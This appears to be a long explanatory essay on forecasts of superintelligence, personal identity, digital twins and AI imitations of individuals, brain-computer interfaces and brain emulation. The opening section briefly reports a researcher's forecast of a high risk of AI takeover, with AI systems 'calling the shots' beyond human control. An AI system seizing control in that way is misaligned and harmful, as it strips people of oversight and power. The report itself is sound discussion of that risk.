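Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his own forecasts in November, when Patel asked him about the coming year in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). A week earlier, he had lectured in Toronto about the risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by "takeover" he meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the American military.

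| Who | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
| The same: superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median year 2047 |
| The same: experts | By 2040, AI matters as much as the rise of humans | 11% chance on average |
| Sacher and colleagues: US adults | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% expect it |
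| The same: Anthropic staff | The same | 91% expect it |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | About a one-third chance |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years | "High risk" |

None of these questions is about the date of an intelligence explosion. Christiano's first forecast comes closest, because it is about superintelligence. The experts' 11 per cent is also relevant, since a technology that mattered as much as the rise of humans would fit most people's idea of a singularity.

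The 91 per cent is the share of staff who expect the discovery, not the probability they give it. The share could be 100 per cent even if every one of them thought the discovery only slightly more likely than not. The experts' median of 2050 and their 25 per cent chance by 2039 both assume that AGI arrives this century. With an 80 per cent chance of that, their overall chance of AGI is roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and roughly 40 per cent by 2050.

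Christiano and the experts were forecasting different events, but most of the gap between their forecasts looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI, so if Christiano gives a one-third chance to superintelligence by November 2027, he should give at least that chance to AI with AGI's abilities by then. The experts gave roughly 20 per cent for 2039. Some of the gap could come from the exact criteria for AGI, because a superintelligence locked inside a laboratory wouldn't be commercially available and the panel might take years to agree about it. Christiano's figure also assumes no slowdown.

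The experts' caution has already made their forecasts somewhat less accurate. Their median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The Mythos preview came within about 18 minutes of that in May, before the survey closed. But forecasters who follow AI most closely have revised their dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures group moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In a later forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group moved them slightly earlier again.

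Anthropic's staff know more than most people about what AI can do, though they also have reasons to believe in their employer's product. Even their expectations fall short of a singularity in the economy. According to the Korean summary, Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, which gave a median growth rate for the American economy in 2030 of 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for other adults. At 17.1 per cent a year, the economy would double about every four and a half years. That is far faster than any large economy has ever grown for long, but output would remain finite.

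Christiano would like his forecast to fail. He thinks laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that he said on Patel's podcast that this might take six to twelve months. Such a pause would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, so if the laboratories agreed to one and no superintelligence had appeared by November 2027, the missed date wouldn't show that Christiano had been wrong.

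## What it would take to reproduce a person

Even a superintelligence could reproduce a person only if there were something definite to reproduce. Philosophers use "person" for anything, human or not, that has the special status an adult human has and a stone lacks, and they disagree about where that status comes from.

### Who counts as a person

In the 1690s, John Locke gave the classic definition of a person as a thinking, intelligent being that has reason and can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. Locke distinguished being a person from being human. He thought a parrot that talked sense would be a rational parrot, not a man.

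In 1976 Daniel Dennett collected six conditions from earlier philosophers:

1. A person is rational.
2. It has beliefs, desires and other states of mind.
3. Others take a certain attitude towards it, treating it as a person.
4. It can take the same attitude towards them.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is self-conscious.

Dennett thought that all six were necessary but doubted that they were enough, because calling something a person is partly a moral judgement.

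Harry Frankfurt proposed a simpler test in 1971: whether a being has desires about its own desires. In his example, two drug addicts both take the drug. One hates the craving and wants to act on a different desire. The other acts on whichever desire is strongest and has no preference about which one that is. Frankfurt called the second addict a "wanton" and counted only the first as a person.

On relational views, recognition by others makes someone a person. *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?* describes one version, in which persons are entities that appear to understand themselves as persons and that other persons treat as persons. It also cites the philosopher Timothy Chappell, who thinks that a being doesn't need qualities such as rationality to count as a person, and that we use these qualities to interpret beings we already take to be persons, as parents do when they talk to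 a newborn.

The accounts give quite different answers in hard cases:

| Account | Infant | Patient with severe dementia | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Not yet | No longer, or only at moments | Talks as if it were one; whether it thinks about itself is disputed |
| Dennett | Lacks language and self-consciousness | Lacks most of the six, though others still treat the patient as a person | Does well on reasoning and language; self-consciousness is disputed |
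| Frankfurt | No, a wanton | Probably not in the late stages | Only if it has desires, and not just sentences about them |
| Relational | Yes, if recognition is enough | Yes, if recognition is enough | Yes, among people who treat it as one |

Dennett's account of personhood is especially favorable to chatbots, because he held that something has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it reliably predicts what it will do. By that standard, a chatbot meets more of the conditions for personhood than a newborn does. Most people would find this absurd, which is a reason to doubt that a list of abilities captures what they mean by "person".

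Relational views handle the infant and the patient better, but they have more trouble with people whom others refuse to recognise. Enslaved people were persons whatever their owners thought. A defender can say that the owners *ought* to have recognised them, but then something about the enslaved people made recognition right, and the defender is again relying on a list of qualities. A purely relational view also implies that a chatbot could be a person in one household but not in another.

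On Locke's account, a perfect upload of a patient in the last stages of dementia would copy someone who had stopped being a person. Her family would presumably want her as she was ten years earlier, so anyone who plans to reproduce a person has to say which point in that person's life to copy.

### Four grades of reproduction

These accounts describe persons in general. A machine could meet all six of Dennett's conditions without resembling anyone who has ever lived. It would then be a new artificial person, which might be a momentous achievement but would not help Ann, who wants to go on living after her brain stops working. Conversely, a chatbot could imitate Ann very well without being a person.

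Reproducing Ann could mean any of four things:

- **Behaviour:** the machine says and does what Ann would.
- **Inner workings:** it is a functional duplicate, whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of her brain.
- **Consciousness:** it has experiences.
- **Identity:** it is Ann, and not merely someone exactly like her.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the next. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of limited length and looks up what to say. A version that stored Ann's replies would talk exactly like her, but nothing inside it would work like her brain. A functional duplicate would lack consciousness if consciousness is essentially biological. A conscious duplicate that started up while Ann was still alive would presumably be somebody else, though philosophers disagree about whether it would be Ann if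 she had died first.

Passing an imitation test wouldn't prove that Ann had survived. Failing one wouldn't prove that she was gone either, because after a severe stroke she might behave nothing like her old self and still be the same conscious individual.

*The desire to upload* (Villegas, 2023) uses a different scale. "Weak" digital immortality is a chatbot with prepared responses, "mimetic" immortality is a perfect but static copy, and "strong" immortality is a conscious person who can change. Villegas defines digital immortality as the persistence of a person's essential pattern of information, so the scale has no separate step for identity. This definition relies on Kurzweil's disputed view that the pattern is the person.

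### Digital twins

Language models have made behaviour much easier to test. In a study that began in 2024, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. Park, Zou and colleagues gave a language model each person's interview and had it answer as that person (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024).

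In the first version of the study, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and raises that figure to about 92 per cent. Given the interview and other survey answers, the simulations match 72.8 per cent of people's answers, while people match 79.5 per cent of their own.

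This comparison makes the simulations look closer to a finished copy than they are. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question, which uses no information about individuals, matches 59.3 per cent of answers. That is already 75 per cent of the real people's score of 79.5. The simulations close about two-thirds of the gap between those scores, which is a fairer measure and still impressive after a two-hour interview and some questionnaires. In the economic games, however, they were no better than assuming that everybody makes the average choice.

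Later tests used more people and a wider range of questions. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. Researchers used it to make "digital twins", language models given one person's answers and set up to respond as that person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their average accuracy as 71.7 per cent, or about 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

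In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8 per cent, where 100 would mean matching the person's answer every time. But the same model scored 74.6 per cent when given only basic facts such as age, sex and income, and 73.4 per cent when given no information about the person.

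Peng and colleagues also tested whether the twins reflected differences between people, which this kind of accuracy doesn't measure. They checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. It was 0.15 when the twins were given only the basic facts, so adding hundreds of personal answers helped, but not much.

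Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured what the twins missed. Suppose the average person rates olives 6 out of 10 and Ann rates them 9. Predicting 6 looks fairly accurate, but it misses the 3 points that distinguish Ann from the average. By comparing answers that people gave about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the variation in such differences was stable and the rest was noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like Ann's fondness for olives, and the twins recovered only about a tenth of it. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everybody did better than the language model.

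This seems to contradict the results from the interviews, where the simulations easily beat guessing the most common answer. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the twins in Twin-2K-500 also did much better on some subjects than others. They recovered roughly a quarter of the stable, question-specific part on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1 per cent on 29 questions about other things. The interviews and surveys covered politics, religion and family, and so did the test that the simulations did well on. A simulation can apparently answer questions close to those the person has already answered, but it's much worse at questions on unrelated subjects.

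A copy would also have to change its mind as the person would. Otherwise, a copy that matched someone's opinions in 2026 could be a poor likeness by 2036. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read interviews with 54 people and predicted their views on health care, public surveillance and housing. The best score was 77.6 per cent for current beliefs and 68.6 per cent for hypothetical new situations, while the people's own consistency was 85.7 per cent. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone's view would change only 49 per cent of the time, though when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time.

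### Fooling the people who know you

A conversation might be a better test than a questionnaire. Language models can already pass for human in text chats. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was human in 73 per cent of rounds. But it is harder to pass for a particular person.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine could imitate one volunteer, using about ten years of his private messages. Judges ranked several replies to the same question by how likely they were to be his. Five strangers who had read a short profile of him often preferred the machine's replies to the real ones. Seven friends who had known him for at least three years most often picked the real ones. The study used a small model, so a current one might fool more of the friends. In an earlier test, *IMPersona* (2025), the best imitation fooled people who knew the original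 44 per cent of the time, including some family members.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell a machine from the man it was imitating, the paper's lead author. The machine could draw on 434,085 messages from his conversations, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted for up to ten minutes with him and the machine at the same time, without knowing which was which. Thirteen identified him correctly. In another ten rounds, the machine and one of his friends competed to imitate him, and the machine won seven.

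Thirteen out of twenty could easily be luck, but it is also compatible with a true success rate of about 80 per cent, so it doesn't show that friends can't tell the difference. The game was hard even without a machine. When friends imitated each other, people identified the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and couldn't ask personal questions that would give the game away, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Someone who suspected that Ann was a copy would ask that kind of question.

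### Likenesses of the dead

Kurzweil has already tried this with his father, a musician who died in 1970. *Digital immortality is a metaphysical mirage* (Egginton, 2025) reports Kurzweil as saying that his rather basic AI version of his father lets them have a kind of relationship. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reports that startups now offer the public something similar, using the emails, photos and voice recordings of the dead. Meta has a patent on a system that would keep posting in a dead user's style, though it has said it has no immediate plans to make it a product.

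Researchers can check a digital twin by asking its original the same question, but they can't do this when the original is dead, as Kurzweil's father is. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a woman, one of 26 people whom researchers at Fudan University studied, who showed a photograph to a chatbot of her dead grandmother. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day and that the woman had wrapped her own scarf round her grandmother's neck. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up. Such a chatbot can alter the memories that people would use to judge it, a danger that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls "mnemonic distortion".

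Many people who use chatbots that imitate dead loved ones are happy with them. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) reports positive findings from a study by Jack Manning, a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) describes a small study which suggests that emotional fit matters more than accuracy in making such chatbots feel real. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of likeness, since a chatbot of a bad-tempered father might well be more comforting if it were patient.

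### A body, a childhood and a society

The historian Michael Bess thinks that copying a brain, however well, would leave out most of what makes a human person. In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, he argues that a record of brain activity at one moment no more captures a person than a millisecond of sound captures Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. People develop over years, as their brains interact with their bodies, their surroundings and other people. A machine given the recording would also need hormones, hunger, pain and memory lapses, and a life among friends, rivals and moral codes. Without these, he says, it might have some sort of consciousness, but not a recognisably human one. He argues that reproducing a person would take far more than a quick scan, though he doesn't claim that recording a lifetime of brain activity is impossible in principle.

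The part about childhood has a fairly good reply. Ann's childhood affects her now only through what it left behind, mainly in her brain and the rest of her body. A copy that preserves those effects as memories, habits and fears doesn't need to repeat her childhood. Unlike a millisecond of sound, which contains no trace of the earlier bars, a brain contains traces of earlier years. Bess's comparison therefore works against recording a moment's activity, but much less well against recording the lasting connections between neurons, as supporters of brain emulation propose.

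The reply is much weaker when the copy is made from records instead of a brain. *Soul Computing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes rebuilding a person's memories, emotional preferences and ways of thinking from a lifetime of messages, recordings and location data. Such data contain little about childhood. The messages used to imitate Wellyanto begin in 2013, when he was already in his teens, so his early life had to come mostly from an autobiography he wrote in an hour. A model could invent the rest, as the grandmother chatbot may have invented the scarf, but then some of the copy's childhood memories would be false.

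The body could be simulated too, although nobody knows in how much detail. People paralysed from the neck down remain themselves, so a person can evidently do without movement and much of the sense of touch. But their brains still receive hormones and signals from the heart and gut, so their case doesn't show that a person could do without a body.

A copy of Ann might not need a simulated society, since it could phone her real friends. If it lived entirely inside a computer, the designers would have to choose its company. The copy would be alone without knowing it if its simulated friends were not persons. If they were realistic enough to be persons, reproducing Ann would require reproducing or creating a whole community. On a relational view of personhood, contact with real people would also matter because how Ann's friends treated the copy would help determine whether it was a person.

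Bess also doubts that the effort would be worth it. A machine that kept all the human limitations would just be another humanlike person, though perhaps a more durable one that could be backed up. Without those limitations, it would have remarkable new abilities, but the original self "would no longer be present to enjoy the experience". That last claim goes too far. Curing Ann's migraines wouldn't replace her with someone else, and neither Locke nor Frankfurt makes hunger or illness a condition of being a person. Bess gives good reasons to think that a copy with a very different body and life would gradually become less human, but it could still be a person.

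## Brain-computer interfaces and the idea of merging with machines

A brain–computer interface takes its data from the brain itself, whereas a digital twin relies only on a person's words. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines through such interfaces. The best-documented one so far is used by a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement and has left his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he has used it at home to talk to his family, browse the internet and keep a full-time job.

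### From electrodes to words

In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. Each electrode picks up electrical spikes from the neurons around its tip. When he tries to speak, the system turns the spikes into words in five steps:

1. It measures the voltage at every electrode 30,000 times a second and filters out slow changes and interference.
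2. It counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, and also measures the overall power of the signal. This gives two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all, every 20 milliseconds.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts these numbers into probabilities for silence and for each of the 39 speech sounds of American English.
4. A language model finds the likeliest sequence of words, from a vocabulary of 125,000, and shows it on a screen.
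5. When he finishes, a large language model rescores the candidate sentences. A synthetic voice that imitates his own from before the illness can then read out the winner.

The last step typically takes just under two seconds. The network keeps retraining as he talks, because the signals drift over time. The same electrodes let him move a cursor by imagining hand movements.

All of this works on attempts to move. His memories and opinions reach the computer only if he tries to say them.

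### Signals in the other direction

An electrode can also pass a small current into the brain and make the neurons around it fire. Doctors have used stimulation for decades, for example to reduce tremors in people with Parkinson's disease. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is developing an implant for blind people called Blindsight. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment*, it bypasses the eyes. Some devices both stimulate the brain and read its signals. Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* describes a stroke patient whose CorTec implant stimulates the brain to help recovery and lets the patient control a computer.

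Stimulating the brain works much less well than recording from it for anything as complex as language. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that speech implants don't use stimulation at all. A decoder can work from a small sample of neurons because many neurons take part in each movement and a language model can correct some of the errors. Stimulation has neither advantage, and an electrode's current activates whatever neurons are nearby, including those with quite different functions.

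It's also unclear what signals to send into the brain. Cochlear implants work well with about two dozen electrodes because the inner ear is laid out by pitch, and deaf people's brains can learn to interpret a crude signal. Nobody has found a similar layout for beliefs or memories, so nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to give someone the thought that Paris is in France. Kurzweil's prediction depends mainly on sending information into the brain, since he expects thoughts from the cloud to appear in people's minds.

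### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink has put its device in more than 30 people. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that American regulators approved the company's first pivotal trial in November, which it needs before it can ask to sell the device. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. McGill writes in *2026 Annual Report*, a personal newsletter, that the company plans to exceed 3,000 electrodes in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028.

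Some other companies put the electrodes elsewhere. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Synchron threads a mesh tube with 16 electrodes into a vein, which avoids opening the skull but gives a much coarser signal. Paradromics, whose electrodes penetrate the brain as Neuralink's do, began human trials in 2026. In September, it announced that its first participant had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in her own words (Paradromics, 2026).

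Speech decoding has improved quickly. The table combines figures from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) and the other reviews and trial reports in this section. The Neuralink result comes from 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's October announcement. Each row describes one person.

| Year | Participant | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
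| 2021 | Stroke survivor | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| 2023 | Person with ALS | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| 2023 | Person with severe paralysis | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| 2024 | The man in Card and colleagues' study | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | The same man, trying to speak aloud | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
| 2026 | The same man, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
| 2026 | Neuralink participant with ALS | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |
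| 2026 | Locked-in person on a ventilator | 50 | Not given | 22% |

For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 160 words a minute for natural conversation and 36 for typing on a phone. Before his implant, the man in Card and colleagues' study managed six or seven words a minute.

Most of these results come from sentences that researchers chose. In his own conversations, which averaged 56 words a minute, the same man rated 53 per cent of sentences as entirely correct, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. The remaining 8 per cent were wrong. Neuralink's figure comes from the participant's first week, and the company hasn't said what the task was. The people who most need an implant may get the least from it. With an unrestricted vocabulary, the decoder got 48 per cent of the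 locked-in participant's words wrong even in the best session.

An implant for merging with a machine would have to last for decades, but the evidence covers only a few years. In Card and colleagues' study, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array still picked up spikes after 19 months. Paradromics (2026) reports stable signals for more than four years in two sheep. Early on, up to 85 per cent of Neuralink's threads slipped out of place, according to McGill, though software changes kept the device working. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains that electrodes on the brain's surface may keep their signal longer because they measure the combined activity of many neurons, so losing a few matters less. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies are too small and follow-up too patchy to call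 any type of implant generally safe.

### What "merging" could mean

Musk says people can avoid being left behind by AI through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence" (quoted in *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider, 2020). He expects implants to progress from repairing injuries to "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically", IBTimes UK reports. Kurzweil goes further. He envisions extra layers of neocortex in the cloud and expects the artificial part of the mind to end up doing nearly all the thinking.

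*The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story by Vance, describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as having AI "fused right into his brain". Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down, but since January 2024 he has been able to move a cursor, send messages and play chess on a laptop by thinking about the movements. The implant has changed his life, but it does the job of a hand on a mouse, and he still works out the chess moves himself.

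Merging with a machine could mean using it as a tool, making it part of one's mind, or replacing one's brain with it. Arbaugh has done only the first. The three are separate rather than stages of one process, because improving a tool doesn't automatically make it part of a mind, and adding something to a mind doesn't replace any of the brain.

### Ten bits per second

A survey of human behaviour by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister casts doubt on the assumption behind Musk's hope for more bandwidth, that the connection is what holds people back. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, they found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at roughly 10 bits per second, equivalent to choosing one option out of about a thousand every second. The figure counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, it counts which key someone presses but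 not how hard they press it.

Implants are already close to this rate. Able-bodied people convey 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, reports that a Neuralink participant has reached 11.32. Speech is harder to measure. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculate that the 2024 version of Card and colleagues' speech system conveyed 9.16 bits per word, out of a possible 9.77 for everyday spoken English. At 56 words a minute, that would be about 8.5 bits per second. The true rate is lower, because the calculation ignores context, and a word the listener could have predicted conveys less. Calculated the same way, ordinary conversation conveys about 26 bits per second, so speech implants could still become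 roughly three times faster.

Communication through a brain-computer interface probably can't become a thousand times faster. Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device, but the company published that benchmark in 2025, before its human trials began. The benchmark measures how much information the hardware can carry, not how fast a person can decide what to say. If people make choices at around 10 bits per second, most of the extra capacity would go unused. A person steering a superintelligence at that speed would be giving it brief instructions, which a keyboard already allows.

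The finding concerns what people do rather than all their brain activity, so it doesn't rule out every kind of high-bandwidth merger. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain, and they carry far more than finished decisions. A machine connected to a brain that closely might share in its thinking. But it would need to exchange signals in both directions with areas well beyond the motor cortex, and no present implant comes close to this.

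### Could an implant be part of a mind?

In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that minds can already extend beyond the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga. They add conditions so that not every book in a library counts. Otto always has the notebook with him, can use it easily and trusts what it says without checking. The information is also there because he accepted it in the past, though they were less sure that this condition was necessary.

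The speech implant does poorly on these conditions. The man who has it can use it for up to 19 hours at a stretch, but only after his carers have spent about 20 minutes connecting cables to his head and starting the computers. He also checks what it produces, because it makes mistakes. One sentence that he rated "mostly correct" came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". More fundamentally, the implant replaces part of the man's voice and does not store beliefs as Otto's notebook does.

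A future implant might let Ann put a question to an AI silently and hear the answer in her head. It would always be with her, and she might come to trust it completely. On Clark and Chalmers's view, whether something is part of her mind depends on the role it plays, not on whether it is inside her skull. The implant should therefore be treated like a phone that she carries everywhere and trusts just as much. If both extend her mind, many people have already merged with machines, without a singularity. If the phone is only a tool because Ann has to consult it, then an implant that she consults is only a faster tool. The AI's answers would also be new to her, unlike the address that Otto wrote down himself, so they would be more like advice from a well-informed friend.

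Even a successful extension wouldn't reproduce anybody. Otto's notebook will probably outlast him, and nobody would say that he lives on in it.

Another worry is that the language model inside a speech implant may put words in the user's mouth. When the brain signals are ambiguous, the model selects the likelier sentence, so its mistakes can look like normal English. At present the user can correct them. The man in Card and colleagues' study changed about one word in eight in the sentences he chose to correct. A more powerful model could write a whole reply from a few faint signals, and a tired user might accept one that was close enough. The user would communicate faster, but less of what he said would come from him. This wouldn't make him a different person, though over many years it could affect how his friends see him, and perhaps how he sees himself.

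### The distance to replacing a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons. Reaching one electrode per neuron would take 26 doublings. The 25,000 electrodes planned for 2028 would account for between four and five of those doublings. If the electrode count doubled every year from now on, it would match the number of neurons around 2053.

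That comparison makes replacement look closer than it is, because an electrode records neural activity but doesn't perform a neuron's function. Even with 86 billion electrodes, doctors would only have a very detailed recording of Ann's brain, and her own neurons would still carry out all of its activity. To replace a neuron, a device would have to model how the neuron responds to its thousands of inputs, connect to all the same cells and then take over without disturbing them.

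Suppose engineers had such a device and wanted to replace 1 per cent of Ann's brain each month, which would take a little over eight years. One per cent is 860 million neurons, and a month has about 2.6 million seconds, so they would have to replace roughly 330 neurons every second. If each device needed a day to learn its neuron's behaviour, about 29 million devices would have to be learning at once. Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Doing this neuron by neuron would mean about 545 a second.

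It might be enough to replace the cerebral cortex, which has only about 16 billion neurons. Replacing 1 per cent of them a month would still mean replacing about 62 a second. These rates don't violate any law of physics, and the tiny robots in Chalmers's version of gradual uploading could work in parallel. But today's implants don't replace any neurons. The closest project that Turner and Schneider mention is Theodore Berger's work at the University of Southern California on an artificial hippocampus. The hippocampus is the part of the brain needed to form new memories, and the artificial one is meant to help people whose own no longer works properly.

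### Chips and the story of a life

Suppose that brain chips did become good enough to store memories or take over parts of the brain. Turner and Schneider ask whether the person would survive, and they answer mainly in terms of two psychological theories:

- On the *psychological continuity* view, Ann continues to exist as long as later stages of her life inherit her memories, beliefs and character from earlier ones.
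- On the *narrative* view, this inheritance is necessary but not enough. Ann must also be able to tell a connected story of her life that explains how its most important events fit together.

Turner and Schneider start with devices outside the head, such as a small camera worn round the neck that takes pictures all day and arranges them into a "lifelog". On the continuity view, a lifelog could strengthen Ann's identity by bringing back memories she would otherwise have lost. On the narrative view, it might weaken her identity. If software picks out the important moments and connects them, Ann's life story becomes a biography instead of an autobiography, and she may stop composing her own. Turner and Schneider leave open whether this would weaken her identity, because it may be enough that Ann can tell the story, whoever put it together.

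The claim about continuity is less secure than it looks. A photograph can bring back a memory that Ann still has. If the memory is gone, she can only learn from the photograph that she was once in Venice, as a stranger could, without remembering it. A chip would have to preserve the effects of the original experience, which is much harder than storing pictures as a lifelog does.

Turner and Schneider think that a chip might manage this, and might even preserve a person's narrative. But they have four reservations:

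- A chip that replaced tissue needed for consciousness might leave Ann without any experiences.
- If a chip can hold Ann's psychology, so can a second chip, and the psychological theories would then seem to count two people as Ann.
- Perfect recall might tempt her to live in the past, and faster thinking might just mean more anxious thoughts.
- The psychological theories might be wrong. If Ann is her brain, then replacing it piece by piece will at some point kill her, even if every piece works perfectly.

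The third is a reason to design chips carefully and has little to do with survival. The others are more serious, and no trial of present implants can settle them, because those implants leave the brain in place. Turner and Schneider don't claim to know which theory is right. They recommend that regulators make sellers tell customers about the disagreement, as drug companies must disclose side effects. They also advise people to add chips alongside healthy brain tissue rather than replace the tissue.

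This advice is sensible for anyone who wants a better memory, but it defeats most of the purpose of merging for people who hope to outlive their bodies, because the brain they keep will still age and die.

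## How far brain emulation has come

Whole brain emulation would replace the biological brain, which implants leave in place. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs for the same internal reasons as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail, and uses "simulation" for a model that only produces the right outputs. By this definition, a chatbot that only matched Ann's answers to every question would not be an emulation of her.

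### From tissue to a running model

The usual plan has six steps, and each involves some guesswork.

| Step | What researchers measure | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its cells in place | How intact the cells look under a microscope | Whether anything important has gone |
| Cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them | The shapes of cells and the positions of synapses, where neurons connect | Most of the chemistry, which electron microscopes barely show |
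| Trace each neuron from slice to slice with software, then correct the errors by hand | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | That the parts nobody has checked are right |
| Work out how each cell and synapse behaves | A few types of cell, in other living animals | Nearly everything else, including most synaptic strengths |
| Run the model | The model's own activity | What the brain was doing at the start |
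| Connect it to a body | How real animals move | How signals become movements, and how the senses feed the brain |

The first three steps produce a connectome. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a large table in which each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. The table doesn't show how much current a synapse passes, how long the signal takes or how easily the receiving neuron fires. It also leaves out hormones and other chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

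A connectome also records the connections between neurons at only one moment. Learning changes those connections, and the connectome doesn't contain the rules for how they change. An emulation of Ann without those rules might remember her childhood but never remember a conversation from the day before.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording from living brains. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half of a worm's neurons, and most are too slow to detect individual spikes.

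### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, after about fifteen years of tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed images. Models can now reproduce the worm's zigzag crawling and some simple responses to its surroundings. They don't reproduce its full behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

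The first map combined parts of several worms, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their connections. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms, so wiring is no longer the main problem. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that let charge in and out of a cell) and had to estimate the rest from other species. Recordings of neural activity are also limited. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, measured less than twice a second for 16 minutes per worm.

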